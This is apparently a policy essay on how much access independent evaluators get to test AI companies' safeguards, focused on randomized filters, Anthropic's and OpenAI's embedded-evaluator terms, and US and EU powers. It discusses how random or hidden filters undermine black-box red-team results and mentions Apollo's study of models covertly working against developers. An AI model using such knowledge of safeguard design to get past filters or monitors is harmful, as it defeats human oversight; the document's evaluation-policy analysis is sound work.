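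For random safeguards, much of the information testers need is not very sensitive. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a safeguard shouldn't depend on keeping secret its probabilities or how often it makes a new random choice, so telling testers these details adds little risk. Knowing which filters a system uses is more sensitive, because an attacker could practise on a similar system. Weights are more sensitive still, but a company that refuses to share them can still tell testers how its system makes random choices.

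#### Cost

Deep access takes staff time on both sides. OpenAI did custom engineering for UK AISI and held meetings about once a week, and Anthropic had daily contact with the institutes during critical phases. Few smaller companies could do this for every outside group.

Testers also need enough time to use their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes three outside researchers who investigated a security incident at OpenAI over a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

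Money may become less of an obstacle at the largest companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But it also says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and an evaluator who depends on the company's money may be reluctant to criticise the company.

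#### Realism

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it shows how the actual system behaves and carries less risk than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

The argument about realism is good, because a test on a component or prototype can miss a fault in the finished product, but it is weaker when a safeguard is random or hidden. A black-box test shows what happened on the tester's accounts during the test, and another account may have a different filter. The tester can't tell whether the results apply to other users without knowing how the operator assigns filters.

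Casper and colleagues don't ask auditors to give up black-box tests, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. For anyone reading an audit, their most useful recommendation is that testers always state what access they had. A report that an attack failed 300 times means little if the reader doesn't know whether the tester saw one filter or several.

### Anthropic's terms for evaluators

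In autumn 2026 both companies began bringing in "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

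| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have the third level. They have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it when it is important enough to an assessment.

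SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has the first level of access and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report. This subject is the closest to Claude's filters, yet SecureBio has much less access than METR. Reviewing a report is also very different from searching for attacks. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture does include red-teaming and tests of safeguards, but when the company announced it in September, the details of what the evaluators would see were still undecided.

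The new terms give evaluators more freedom to publish. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions. Under the new terms, the company can't veto METR's findings, but it can still redact much of the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's research, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

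That arrangement could work reasonably well for a random filter. METR could say that it had tested every variant and report how often attacks succeeded, while Anthropic redacted the details of the filters. The report would be much less useful if the redactions also hid whether the filter was random or how many attempts the testers made.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation. The list includes versions of models saved during training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff.

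Each organisation has a narrow subject:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will review tests of alignment that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

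*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. They don't cover the filters that stop the public from misusing ChatGPT, so they don't replace the kind of testing that UK AISI did in 2025.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships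 over time.

Informal conversations may matter more for a hidden safeguard than for a documented one. An engineer might mention that one group of users gets a different filter, which the tester would never think to ask about. Testers also have little time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot lasting only six weeks, while UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 and found new flaws as the safeguards changed.

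### Government powers, and whether any terms cover random safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the American government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it covers random safeguards. Thirty days might be enough to test a fixed filter, but the operator of a random filter may not have chosen its settings a month before release.

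Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. The article doesn't mention random safeguards, though source code would normally show how a system makes its random choices. It is less clear whether access to a "model" includes a separate filter that the company runs alongside it.

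OpenAI's published list of resources doesn't name random seeds, probabilities or redraw frequencies, although the source code and documentation on the list could contain them. The three kinds of information that Anthropic says it withholds from METR don't obviously include a random filter's settings, so METR could presumably ask for those settings.

A tester shouldn't have to discover by accident that a safeguard is random. An access agreement could require the company to disclose any random choice that affects what the system blocks, including the probability of each option and how often the choice is redrawn, and to let the tester select each variant. It should also let the tester publish that the safeguard is random and how often it is redrawn, even if the company removes every other detail of the design from the published report.
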